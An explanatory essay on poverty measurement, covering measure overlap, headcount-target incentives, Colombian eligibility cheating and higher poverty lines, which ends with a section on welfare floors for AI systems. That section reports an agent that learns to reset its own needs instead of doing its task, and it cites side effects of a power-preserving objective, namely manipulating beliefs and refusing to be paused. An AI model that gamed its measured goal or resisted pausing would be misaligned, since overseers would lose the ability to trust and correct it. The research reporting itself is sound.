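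They also cite a test that doesn't depend on the choice of scale, which is whether the chance of gaining assets ever jumps as starting assets rise. Karlan and colleagues found jumps in both the cheap-cow and the expensive-cow areas when they divided households into tenths, but not when they used bands of equal width. The evidence for a threshold at $504 is therefore weak, although some families may well face a threshold of their own. On a World Bank blog, Edward Jee describes combining data from 27 programmes in 17 countries. According to Balboni and colleagues, he found signs of traps in about half of the studies, but concluded that only some of the people in those places were trapped.

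The programme's average benefits were still large, as Karlan and colleagues confirm. *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra-Poor Program* (Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma, 2021) found that a similar gift of assets in India still raised income and consumption ten years later. One main reason was that families had moved into better-paid jobs, often by migrating. A lasting gain therefore doesn't prove that a family has crossed an asset threshold.

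Even a family that crosses an asset threshold may remain poor. The World Bank's David McKenzie observes in *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that the assets of Bangladeshi families above the threshold would settle at only about $800, compared with $410 for those below it. He suspects that lack of schooling and where they lived held the women back more than lack of a cow.

People who rise above the line may also lose what they have gained. A randomised trial of a cheaper programme in rural Ethiopia, with smaller cash transfers and lighter support, found modest gains in savings and livestock income but no lasting improvement in consumption or food security. *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, suggests that such help may be too little, particularly where shocks are common. The amount of help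 may not fully explain the result, since an earlier study of a fuller programme in Ethiopia also found that the effects faded. A drought can kill the cow of a family that has just crossed a threshold, so in such places a one-off gift may have lasting benefits only if it comes with insurance or emergency aid.

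## Do the different methods pick out the same people?

Two methods can give a country the same poverty rate but count different people as poor. To find out how often this happens, researchers apply several definitions to the same households. With two measures, the results fit in a table with four cells. In this example, each measure finds 20 poor people in a population of 100:

| | Poor by measure B | Not poor by measure B | Total |
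|---|---|---|---|
| Poor by measure A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not poor by measure A | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Both measures give a poverty rate of 20% in this group of 100 people, but only 10 people are poor by both, while 30 are poor by at least one. An office that used measure A to award a benefit would miss half the people who are poor by measure B. The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce, since only about four people would be poor by both if the measures were unrelated.

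### Three measures in one British survey

*Overlaps in Dimensions of Poverty* (Bradshaw and Finch, 2003) applied three definitions of poverty to a 1999 survey of about 1,300 British households. It found that 18.8% were poor by the income measure (less than 60% of median income before housing costs), 17.2% by the deprivation measure (unable to afford four or more things that most people called necessities), and 19.6% by the subjective measure (an income they put below what a household like theirs needed to stay out of poverty).

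| Poor by | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Income only | 7.7% |
| Subjective measure only | 5.0% |
| Deprivation only | 4.0% |
| Deprivation and subjective measure | 5.5% |
| Income and subjective measure | 3.4% |
| Income and deprivation | 1.8% |
| All three | 5.6% |

A third of respondents were poor by at least one measure, but fewer than 6% were poor by all three. About two-thirds of those who lacked the necessities also felt poor, but only 40% of those on low incomes lacked the necessities.

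Bradshaw and Finch wrote that if the three measures were unrelated, 3.6% of people would still be poor by all three, almost as many as they actually found. This appears to be a mistake, because multiplying the three poverty rates gives only 0.6%. The actual overlap is about nine times that. The measures are clearly related, but not closely enough for one to replace another.

The choice of measure also affects which groups look poorest. Retired households made up 36% of the low-income group but only 17% of the deprived group, so a government that relied on income would direct more of its help to pensioners.

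### Survey errors and different levels

Measures can disagree because of errors in the data, because one sets a higher standard than the other, or because they measure different things.

Errors alone can cause a lot of disagreement, even between surveys that measure the same thing. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 are truly poor, and two surveys both use income to identify them. Each survey misses 40 of the 200 and wrongly includes 40 of the other 800, so each counts 200 people as poor. If the errors in one survey are unrelated to those in the other, on average only 130 people will be counted as poor in both, of whom 128 are truly poor.

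Real income data contain errors large enough to change poverty rates. Statisticians in Wales recently began linking survey answers to administrative records. According to the Welsh Government's *Relative income poverty*, this generally lowered poverty rates by one or two percentage points, and the pensioner rate by four points in one period. The UK government has made the same change to its income figures, but according to *Households Below Average Income*, its report on the methods, this doesn't affect statistics on material deprivation. Better income data can therefore change the overlap between income poverty and material deprivation even if nobody's answers about necessities change.

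Two methods can seem to disagree about who is poor simply because one counts far more people as poor than the other. In *Alternative realities*, Franco, Harriss-White and colleagues compared several definitions of poverty in India and Peru, using a large existing dataset and a small survey of their own in each country. In Peru, where children counted as poor in education if they were out of school, 93% of the children who were poor in money were not poor in education. But 54% of Peruvians were below the national poverty line, while only 7% of children were out of school. If the poverty rate among children was also 54%, at least 87% of poor children would have been in school even if every out-of-school child was poor.

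### A higher line or different people?

The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Households living below a Minimum Income Standard* reports that 37.5% of people in the UK were below the Minimum Income Standard (MIS) in 2023/24. In the same year, 20% had less than 60% of median income after housing costs, according to a government statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

Most of the gap of 17.5 percentage points is due to level, since nearly everyone below 60% of the median is also below MIS. The foundation also counts people with less than 75% of MIS, which brings the two rates much closer together:

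| Group, 2023/24 | Below MIS | Below 75% of MIS | Below 60% of median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.5% | 23.1% | 20% |
| Children | 52.6% | 36.0% | 27% |
| Working-age adults | 36.3% | 22.6% | 19% |
| Pensioners | 22.9% | 9.2% | 12% |

Lowering MIS by a quarter removes 14.4 of the 17.5 points. The rest is partly a difference in who counts as poor. Children make up about 33% of people below 75% of MIS and 30% of those below the relative line, while pensioners make up about 7% and 11% respectively. These age differences are small, but the two lines may also pick out different people within each age group.

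The Joseph Rowntree Foundation leaves disability benefits out of income and subtracts childcare costs, so a parent with a large nursery bill can fall below MIS on an income well above the relative line. London is among the three regions with the highest rates of relative child poverty, but the North East replaces it when researchers use MIS.

These comparisons are approximate because the relative rates use the newly linked income data and the MIS rates don't. If linking lowered the UK pensioner rate as much as it once did in Wales, even more pensioners would have fallen below the relative line in the older data, and the difference in age mix would be larger.

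### Different things measured

Even with perfect data and matching levels, a measure of money would pick out different people from a measure of health or schooling. In India, 60% of the illiterate adults in Franco and colleagues' comparison were not poor in money. About 64% of people in the poorest tenth of the population were illiterate, but so were 33% of those in the richest tenth, so even a poverty line that put 90% of Indians in poverty would miss many people who couldn't read. Adults who are well off may still be unable to read because they had no school to go to as children.

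Public services also weaken the link with income. A poor family may have a free school and a clean public tap nearby, while a richer one lives in a village without either. Bradshaw and Finch point out that someone who has just lost a job may have a low income but still own a good coat and a refrigerator, while someone who has just found work may not yet have replaced what wore out while they were unemployed. Housing costs can have a similar effect. London had relatively little income poverty in their survey but a lot of deprivation, perhaps because they measured income before subtracting rent.

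These patterns suggest that mismatches are not just random error. Klasen and Villalobos (2019), in *Diverging Identification of the Poor*, also describe the divergence between monetary and multidimensional poverty in Chile from 1992 to 2017 as non-random.

### Money and the global MPI

The surveys behind the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) usually contain no data on income or consumption, so researchers can't use them to check whether the people the MPI counts as poor are also poor in monetary terms. Evans, Nogales and Robson (2020), in *Monetary and Multidimensional Poverty*, therefore used six national surveys with data on both kinds of poverty. Their samples ranged from 17,465 people in Uganda to 348,258 in Brazil. Four of the surveys lacked one of the MPI's health indicators.

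The table gives averages over nine pairings of a money line ($1.90, $3.20 or $5.50 a day) with an MPI cutoff (a fifth, a third or a half). Its last column shows how many people would be poor by both measures if the two were unrelated.

| Country | Poor by both | Money only | MPI only | Poor by both, as a share of those poor by either | Poor by both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% | 10% | 0.7% |
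| Ecuador | 3.0% | 11.2% | 5.1% | 16% | 1.2% |
| Bolivia | 5.8% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 21% | 2.7% |
| Ghana | 18.7% | 15.7% | 21.3% | 34% | 13.8% |
| Uganda | 34.5% | 25.5% | 13.3% | 47% | 28.7% |
| Ethiopia | 61.3% | 22.2% | 8.1% | 67% | 57.9% |

Evans and colleagues concluded that the measures agree least in the poorest countries. They counted agreement about who isn't poor as well as about who is. Brazil scores 85% this way, but nearly all of that comes from the 83.5% of Brazilians who are poor by neither measure. Among people who are poor by at least one measure, the overlap is smallest in Brazil and largest in Ethiopia.

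But Ethiopia's overlap is large mostly because each measure counts most of the population as poor, so many people are bound to be counted by both. The MPI classes 69% of all Ethiopians as poor, and only slightly more, 73%, of those who are poor in money. Even among the quarter of Ethiopians with the highest consumption, the average deprivation score was 0.33, about the level at which the global MPI counts someone as poor.

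Part of the mismatch again arises because the two methods count different shares of people as poor. In Ghana, 13% of people were below the monetary line of $1.90 a day, while 40% were poor by the MPI at its usual cutoff of a third. So at least 27% of the population had to be poor by the MPI alone.

The measures agree more closely on which countries are poorer than on which people are poor. Across 90 countries, Evans and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between poverty rates at those same two thresholds, which means that the measures put about 83% of pairs of countries in the same order. But among the 30 poorest countries, the correlation was only 0.14, and the measures agreed on about 57% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

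More recent data come from the World Bank's own multidimensional measure, which covers income, schooling and basic services but not health. Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure*, estimate that 16.7% of people in 100 economies were poor by this measure around 2023, compared with 11.2% by the $3 line alone. The measure counts everyone below the $3 line as poor, so a third of the people it counts as poor were above that line. In South Asia the share was about two-thirds, mainly because of poor sanitation and a lack of schooling.

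### Requiring both, accepting either, or choosing by purpose

A government with two measures can require people to be poor by both, accept either, or choose one to suit each programme. If the mismatches are due to error, the effects of the first two rules are easy to calculate. With the 200 truly poor people and the two imperfect surveys described earlier, the results are:

| Rule | People counted as poor | Truly poor people missed | Others wrongly counted |
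|---|---|---|---|
| One survey | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Poor in both surveys | 130 | 72 | 2 |
| Poor in either survey | 270 | 8 | 78 |

Requiring people to qualify under both methods makes sense when money is short and wrongly including someone is the worse mistake. Accepting people who qualify under either method is better when missing someone could be disastrous, as with emergency food.

Bradshaw and Finch favoured looking for people who are poor by several measures at once. In their survey, 62% of those who were poor by all three measures (low income, deprivation and feeling poor) had no worker in the household, and 84% were unable to take part in three or more social activities. Among people who were poor by none, both figures were 6%. This is good evidence that poverty by all three measures is severe, though only 69 respondents were in that group. It doesn't show that people outside the group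 weren't poor. Requiring only low income and deprivation gave quite similar figures, 56% and 81%, so asking whether people felt poor added little.

In the UK in 2024/25, 24% of children were materially deprived, but only 16% were both deprived and in a household with a low income after housing costs. A measure that requires both therefore leaves out a third of deprived children. Some of these children's parents may have misreported their income or what they could afford, but others may have had debts or the extra costs of a disability.

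Evans and colleagues build the opposite rule into a single index by adding money to the MPI as a fourth dimension. They give each dimension a quarter of the weight and lower the cutoff from a third to a quarter, so anyone who is poor in money reaches the cutoff on that alone. The weights on the original indicators shrink by a quarter, so a score of a third on the original MPI contributes a quarter to the new score. The index therefore counts exactly the people who are poor by at least one of the two measures.

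This avoids choosing between the measures, but it can count too many people as poor to guide spending. In Ethiopia, the index counted 81% of people as poor with a money line of $1.40 a day and 89% with a line of $2.40. A programme that could help only a fifth of Ethiopians would need another way to choose whom to help.

When the measures capture different needs, a mismatch between them isn't necessarily an error. A family with enough money but no clean water has a real problem, yet a rule that requires low income would exclude it. A rule that accepts either criterion would include the family, but would group it with people who have water and no money. Cash would help those people but wouldn't connect the family to a water main.

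The best way to deal with this is to choose each measure to suit its purpose. An office that pays cash benefits can use income, adjusted for unavoidable costs, while a water authority can look for homes without a safe supply. But some people may then fall outside every programme, as when no agency is responsible for adults who can't read. Publishing how the measures overlap would make such gaps easier to see, and *Multidimensional poverty analysis* (2012) suggests simple Venn diagrams for this. The UK's Child Poverty Strategy already tracks two headline measures, relative low income and *Deep material poverty*, without requiring children to be poor by both.

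How much the mismatches matter also depends on the purpose. Hick, in *Does measuring poverty multidimensionally make a difference?*, distinguishes finding vulnerable individuals from finding vulnerable groups. The choice of measure is likely to matter more for finding individuals, as with the choice of equivalence scale.

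## What goes wrong when getting people over the line becomes the goal?

Once a government promises to lower a poverty figure, the choice of measure also affects which poor people the government has most reason to help. Suppose five people live on $1, $2, $2.90, $5 and $20 a day, the poverty line is $3, and an official can give one of them ten cents a day. Giving it to the person on $2.90 cuts the headcount ratio from 60% to 40%. Giving it to the person on $1 lowers the squared gap 39 times as much but leaves the headcount unchanged, so an official who has to show a lower headcount will pass over the poorest person.

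### Spending a fixed budget

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, showed how the best way to spend a fixed anti-poverty budget depends on the measure of poverty. They imagined a government that knows everyone's income, has already raised the money, and can give any amount to any poor person. To lower the headcount as far as possible, it should start with the richest of the poor and lift as many as it can over the line. To lower the squared gap as far as possible, it should raise the poorest person to the level of the next poorest, then raise both together, and so on until the money runs out. The poverty gap falls by the same amount whichever poor people get the money, provided nobody gets more than they need to reach the line, so the aim of lowering it doesn't determine who should be helped first.

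With $1.10 a day to spend on the five people, the results are:

| Aim | Incomes of the three poor people afterwards | Headcount | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | $1, $2, $2.90 | 60% | 0.207 | 0.111 |
| Lowest headcount | $1, $3, $3 | 20% | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| Lowest squared gap | $2.05, $2.05, $2.90 | 60% | 0.133 | 0.040 |

Bourguignon and Fields add that the headcount would fall even further if the government could take money from the poorest and give it to people near the line. To lower Sen's index the most, the government may have to give money to the richest of the poor, the poorest, or a mixture. In one example from Bourguignon and Fields, the line is $20, and one poor person has ten cents, eight have $10 each and one has $19.90. With $10.10 to spend, the government lowers Sen's index most by giving ten cents to the person with $19.90 and nearly all the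 rest to the poorest.

No government knows incomes this precisely, but ministers do choose between reforms that differ in the same way. Britain's household benefit cap limits how much many out-of-work families can receive. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, removing the cap alone would lift only 10,000 children over the poverty line, but it would make some of the poorest children considerably less poor. A minister with a headcount target has little reason to remove it. The headcount can also hide worsening poverty. In *Plumbing the Depths*, Edmiston found that poverty in Britain was getting deeper while the poverty rate was apparently flat.

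### "Poverty plus a pound"

Britain's Labour government aimed to halve the number of children in relative poverty between 1998/99 and 2010/11. The number fell from 3.4 million to 2.3 million, missing the target by 600,000. In *The Abbey Centre*, a 2012 speech, the Conservative minister Iain Duncan Smith blamed an approach he called "poverty plus a pound". He said that giving one more pound to a family a pound below the line might be enough to hit a target, but did nothing for people at the very bottom. According to BBC News' *Nick Clegg promises to overhaul social mobility*, Clegg, the Liberal Democrat deputy prime minister, had said two years earlier that Labour spent huge sums pushing households just over the line, sometimes by only a few pounds a week.

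Labour's spending on families with children doesn't fit this description well. *Labour's record on cash transfers, poverty, inequality and the lifecycle 1997-2010* shows that annual spending on benefits and tax credits for children rose from £16 billion to nearly £40 billion after inflation. All families with children gained, and those on lower incomes gained most. The main payment, the Child Tax Credit, went at the same rate to parents out of work and parents in low-paid jobs. A government seeking the largest fall in the number of people below the poverty line would have targeted the money more narrowly. Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2010), in *Child Poverty in the UK since 1998-99*, found that tax and benefit reforms were very important in explaining the large fall in child poverty.

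Duncan Smith repeated the charge in his foreword to *Child Poverty in the UK* (2012), the official report on the target by the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. Yet the report's figures show that the number of poor children fell by 47% in workless households and by only 19% in households where somebody worked. Workless families seem less likely to have been just below the line, although the figures don't show how far below it either group had been.

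The IFS (2010) found that between 1996–97 and 2007–08 incomes grew fairly evenly across most of the distribution, but more slowly than average for the poorest 5%. This gives some support to the claim that Labour's policies left people at the bottom behind, but hardly any to the claim that the policies mainly moved families from just below the poverty line to just above it.

Child poverty fell by 1.1 million, but 300,000 of that fall came in the final year, mainly because median income dropped sharply and lowered the relative poverty line. Duncan Smith pointed this out, although that year was his own government's first. Measuring the poverty gap instead wouldn't have helped, because a lower line shrinks the gap too.

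Governments can also improve the figures by changing the measure. In 2015, according to The Independent, Clegg accused the Conservatives of rewriting the definition of child poverty to hide the effects of benefit cuts. The IFS's *Response to government's Child Poverty Strategy* (2025) points out that the current government's strategy has no numerical target. Without a target, ministers have less reason to concentrate on families near the line, but voters also have no agreed standard for judging whether the strategy has failed.

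### Scores just below the cutoff in Colombia

When a line decides who gets a benefit, people gain by appearing to be below it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found this in Colombia's Census of the Poor. Between 1994 and 2003, interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling and family circumstances. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

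In a 2010 version of the study, Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people in towns. At first the scores showed no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and interviews surged before the 1997 mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula for the score. From 1998 there were far more families just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew in the following years.

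General household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, showed no jump at 47, and interviewers visited much the same mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods as before. This makes it less likely that families had really become poorer or that officials had got better at finding the poor. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers instead of typing in a false score.

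They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with nearly identical answers, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, with the same recorded schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. This search could only catch crude copying, so the 415,000, about 2% of the records, are a poor guide to the total amount of cheating.

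The evidence that politicians were responsible is less direct. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, as one would expect if mayors or their parties were buying votes with health insurance. But the effect was modest. Where the winner's margin in the previous election was about 18 percentage points smaller, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Households could also have contributed to the jump by lying, and interviewers could have helped them.

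Keeping the formula secret would make cheating harder, but then a family couldn't check why the office had refused it. Reducing the subsidy gradually would weaken the incentive to cheat. If the subsidy shrank by a tenth with each point between 43 and 52, lowering a family's score by one point would gain it a tenth of the subsidy instead of all of it. This would protect better against small lies than large ones, because an official who can invent a whole interview could still lower the family's score by ten points.

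### People just above the line

The squared gap corrects the headcount's bias towards people near the line, but like every measure that satisfies the focus axiom, it ignores gains above the line. Pritchett and Viarengo (2026) argue in *Raising the Bar* that this is hard to defend when the line is very low. In their example, an Indonesian household at the third percentile of consumption was already above the World Bank's earlier extreme poverty line of $2.15 in 2017 PPP dollars. A gain for that household does not affect the measure, just like a gain for the median Danish household, which consumes 30 times as much, although the same gain for a household a cent poorer than the Indonesian one does.

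The conflict arises because extra money keeps improving people's lives above the line. Studies of life satisfaction find that these gains continue well above $6.85 a day, then the highest of the World Bank's three lines. Pritchett and Viarengo therefore want to keep the extreme-poverty line and add an upper one of $21.50, where ignoring further gains would do less harm. Pritchett had already proposed a line of about $15 in *Who is not Poor?* in 2003, based on the national lines of the Bank's member countries.

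Two criteria, applied to four indicators, determine the new line. The first, achievement, is that people at the line should have a material standard of living that counts as adequate anywhere in the world. The second, "near enough satiation", is that an extra dollar above the line should do so little good that giving it no weight is nearly right.

| Indicator | At $6.85 a day | At higher levels |
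|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra dollar, by an assumed formula | 18% of its value at $2.15 | 3% at $21.50 |
| Share of spending that goes on food | Nearly half | A third at $20.10; 22% at $41.50 |
| Chance that a household meets six basic conditions | 51% in Bangladesh | 90% at $23.80, the median for five countries |
| National index of basic living conditions (1 to 100) | 54.5, about the level of India or Ghana | 76.5 at $21.50, about the level of Thailand or Türkiye |

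The formula in the first row makes the value of an extra dollar proportional to 1/y^1.5, where y is income, so someone with ten times the income gets about a thirty-second as much good from it. The exponent of 1.5 is in the middle of published estimates. By the same formula, a dollar still does about five times as much good at the upper line of $21.50 as at the Danish median of $65.50, so people at that line are far from the point where more income stops helping. Pritchett and Viarengo also calculate that someone on $21.50 has 57% of the median Dane's utility, or welfare. That percentage means little, because adding a constant to everyone's utility would change it without changing the value of a dollar to anyone.

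In the second row, the food share of a third comes from Orshansky's thresholds, and 22% is the share that the poorest fifth of Europeans spend on food.

The six conditions are electricity, safe water, a decent unshared toilet, completed primary school for older children, no underweight child, and no child who died before age five. In Bangladesh, a household has a 90% chance of meeting them all only if it is wealthier than 99.88% of others. Pritchett and Viarengo set the line at $29.20, the consumption of somebody at that percentile. The figure depends on the shape they assume for the top of the distribution, because few surveyed households are that rich. In Pakistan, the estimated chance never rose above 74% at any level of wealth.

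Setting a line from these conditions has a more basic problem. Several of them depend on public services, and where the government provides these, many families could meet the conditions on far less than $21.50 a day, as in Sri Lanka. The estimate shows how rich households are when they reliably meet the conditions now, which may be far richer than they need to be.

All four indicators suggest that $6.85 is too low to mark the end of poverty. With a poverty line of $21.50, 99.4% of Pakistanis, 59% of people in Türkiye and about 5% of Americans are poor. In VoxDev's *What the $1-a-day global poverty line gets wrong* (2026), Pritchett argues that nearly everyone in Pakistan lives in conditions that Danes would regard as poor, though most are not desperate.

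A low line can also make the needs of poor countries look small. Pritchett and Viarengo cite a World Bank estimate that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add 4.9% to global carbon emissions by 2050, while getting everyone to $6.85 a day would add 45.9%.

Max Roser of Our World in Data has proposed an even higher line, about $30 a day, arguing that a global standard should reflect what rich countries regard as poverty. The World Bank bases its lowest line on the poorest countries' standards, and it could likewise base its highest on the richest countries'. But rich countries' lines are mostly relative, so a global line based on them would keep rising as those countries grew.

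### Measures without a line

The Center for Global Development's *What Do We Want Out of Poverty Measures?* (2026) explains a measure, proposed by the economist Olivier Sterck, that needs no poverty line. It is the average number of days people take to consume a dollar's worth of goods. Someone on $1 a day takes one day, someone on $2 takes half a day and someone on $20 takes a twentieth of a day. The average for the five people is 0.42 days. Giving ten cents more to the person on $1 lowers that average about eight times as much as giving it to the person on $2.90, and over 300 times as much as giving it to the person on $20. Anyone's gain lowers the average, and crossing $3 has no extra effect.

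The World Bank already publishes a close relative, the Prosperity Gap, which Aart Kraay, Sterck and others designed. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach $25 a day:

(1/n) × Σ (25 / yᵢ)

For the five people it is 10.5, which is 25 times Sterck's average. The $25 sets the units but isn't a poverty line, because people above it still count.

Measures of this kind are very sensitive to the lowest incomes in a survey. If an interviewer recorded the person on $1 as having ten cents, the average would jump from 0.42 days to 2.2, but the headcount wouldn't change. Since the lowest figures are often mistakes, statisticians would have to decide which to believe.

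The Center for Global Development also doubts that the public would take to a measure without a line. Writers began to cover global poverty much more once they had "$1 a day" to quote. Welfare offices need a cutoff too, and even a benefit that tapers off has to start or stop at some income level.

### Would a higher line help the wrong people?

World Bank economists Daniel Mahler, Christoph Lakner and Umar Serajuddin replied to the proposals for higher lines in August 2026. They argue that the world needs a line that looks extremely low to people in rich countries, though it need not be exactly $3. Raising the line from $3 to $30 would shift attention at the margin to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, which have the largest shares of people just below $30. At $45, it would shift to Czechia and Poland. Meanwhile, the incomes of the poorest tenth of the world's people have grown by only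 0.1% a year over the past decade, and dozens of countries still have extreme poverty rates above 40%.

The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption has risen by about 70% worldwide since 1990 but by only 10% among the extremely poor. The poverty line itself creates part of this gap. If three people living on $1, $2 and $2.90 a day all become 10% richer, the third crosses the line and drops out of the average. The average below the line then falls from $1.97 to $1.65, although everyone has gained. The figure for the poorest tenth is more convincing, because that group doesn't shrink when its members become richer.

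The argument about Slovakia and Hungary applies to the headcount, for the reason Bourguignon and Fields gave. Pritchett and Viarengo want the Bank to keep the extreme line and to use the poverty gap or the squared gap with the upper line of $21.50. They don't recommend setting priorities by a headcount at that upper line. The squared gap would give a Malawian on $1 much higher priority than a Slovak on $29.

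But Pritchett and Viarengo's preferred measures would still favour the poorest much less than their own reasoning implies. With a line of $21.50 a day, the poverty gap gives an extra dime the same weight whether it goes to someone on $6.85 or someone on $2.15. The squared gap gives the better-off person's dime about three-quarters of the weight of the poorer person's, while Pritchett and Viarengo's own formula for the value of money gives it only 18%. The World Bank's economists have good reason to worry that a high line would draw attention away from the poorest, even if it wouldn't shift attention as far as Slovakia. The Prosperity Gap, which Pritchett and Viarengo also support, avoids this problem because it gives the better-off person's dime only about a tenth of the weight.

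The Bank's economists haven't explained why a gain for someone on $3.10 shouldn't count. Their higher lines of $4.20 and $8.30 have the same problem at higher incomes. The Prosperity Gap is a better answer, and because the Bank already publishes it, the two sides disagree less than the argument over $21.50 suggests.

Both sides may also overestimate how much the line affects spending. Kenny (2024), in *An End to Extreme Poverty?*, concludes that donors have largely ignored it when deciding where aid goes. Once he allows for average national income, countries with higher poverty rates don't receive more aid per person. If that is right, Malawi gets little extra aid because of the $3 line and would lose little under a higher one.

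## How could an AI system be given a floor of human welfare to protect?

An AI system that hands out money or food would have the same reason as an official to favour people just below the line if its designers gave it a headcount target. A system with a floor would instead secure a minimum for each person it affects, without trying to maximise a welfare score. Researchers have worked out several formal versions of a floor, and at least one government has used machine learning to choose who gets aid. But no developer is known to have built such a floor into a public, general-purpose AI assistant.

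### Three ways to write a floor

Let w be a person's welfare and z the level that counts as enough. A designer could tell the system to:

- maximise the number of people whose w is at least z;
- minimise the total shortfall, Σ max(0, z − w);
- ensure that each person has at least a stated probability, p, of reaching z.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when there are only forty units. They use the case to show that equal division can be disastrous. It also separates the three rules:

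| How the system divides 40 units | Survivors | Total shortfall | Each person's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four units each | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Five units each to the eight who are easiest to reach | 8 | 10 | 100% for eight, 0% for two |
| Five units each to eight people chosen by lot | 8 | 10 | 80% |

The first rule saves eight people but allows the system to abandon the two who live furthest away. The second rates all three divisions as equally good, including equal division, which kills everybody. Squaring the shortfalls makes equal division the best option, with a score of 10 against 50 for each of the other two. The third rule requires a lottery if p is 80%. If p is 95%, no division satisfies it, and the designer has to specify what the system should do instead.

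The headcount works well here because outcomes drop sharply below five units. Most incomes have no such threshold, and then the first rule has the headcount's usual fault of passing over the poorest. The second, like the poverty gap, counts a meal the same whether it goes to a starving person or to someone nearly at the floor. The third ignores how far people fall below the floor, as measures of vulnerability often do, so it treats a 5% chance of starving as no worse than a 5% chance of missing one meal. It also ignores whether people's risks coincide. With p at 95%, a system serving 1,000 people could satisfy the rule if about 50 fell short every year, or if all 1,000 fell short in one year out of twenty.

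Only the third rule clearly gives the system a stopping point. A system can never be certain that everyone has enough, so under the first two rules it can always do slightly better by acquiring more resources or watching people more closely. This conclusion is inferred from the formulas, not from experiments.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compares the first two rules when they govern cash transfers. It used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to train algorithms that set each household's payment using only characteristics that officials might realistically check, such as housing materials. Minimising the headcount still favoured households near the line, while minimising the poverty gap gave poorer households at least as much as richer ones. The gap rule was also no more expensive for a given cut in the headcount, so it looks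 clearly better for cash transfers. But using it to cut extreme poverty to 1% would cost $211 billion a year, four times what the same reduction in the gap would cost if officials knew exactly how poor everyone was.

### Agents that aim for an acceptable range

AI agents usually learn or plan by maximising the expected total of some reward, which can lead them to exploit flaws in how the designer defined that reward. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, instead give the agent a range of acceptable totals, called an aspiration. In one example, the agent has to buy ten apples and oranges for at most €1 each. Any basket that meets those terms is acceptable, so the agent gains nothing by searching for cheaper fruit.

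At each step, the agent works out which totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, that keeps its expected total within the range, and adjusts the range for the next step. Many choices usually qualify, so designers can add safety criteria, such as staying close to how people normally do the task. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any feasible aspiration if it has an accurate model of a finite environment.

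However, an expected total is an average, so a plan with an even chance of providing twelve units of food or none averages six and meets a floor of five. Dima and colleagues also show how to require that each of several events has at least a given probability. If each event is "this person has enough", the result is the third rule. That application is an inference, and it would be hard to carry out at scale. The method needs one more reference plan than it has measures, so protecting 10,000 residents separately would take 10,001 plans.

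Limiting how much reward an agent can get doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave a simulated agent three needs that grew over time and rewarded it for relieving them. The agent could earn a separate reward by finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. It learned this task in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when it also had an action that reset its needs to zero.

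The agent could have earned more reward by doing the task it neglected. Relieving needs could earn it at most 0.75 per attempt, and some route to the goal earned more in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, but the learning algorithm failed to find those routes. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset solved the problem in every run of one version of the task. The experiment provides little direct evidence about protecting people, because the needs were the agent's own and the setting was a tiny grid world. It does show that a capped goal can fail if the system can alter the measurement, as officials did when they changed families' answers in Colombia's Census of the Poor.

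Jobst Heitzig, one of the four researchers behind the aspiration method, has since worked on a goal with no threshold. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures people's power by how many possible goals they could attain, whatever they actually want. Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has a power of log₂ k. The formula for combining different people's power gives most weight to the least powerful. With its inequality parameter set to 1, it is equivalent to minimising the sum of 1/k across people. Giving a third attainable goal to someone who has two lowers that sum by 1/6, while giving an eleventh to someone who has ten lowers it by only 1/110.

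This has the same form as the World Bank's Prosperity Gap, with options in place of income. It doesn't require a definition of how much is enough, but it doesn't guarantee anybody a minimum. It also brings back maximisation, though in a softened form. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

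### Floors for language models and decision rules

Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two responses they prefer, then pooling the answers. Pooling can produce a model that suits most people and serves a few badly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, add a floor for each person:

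maximise Σ aₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

Here Uₙ is how well the model's choices suit person n compared with random choices, aₙ is that person's weight, and bₙ is their floor. If every bₙ is zero, nobody is worse off than they would be with random choices.

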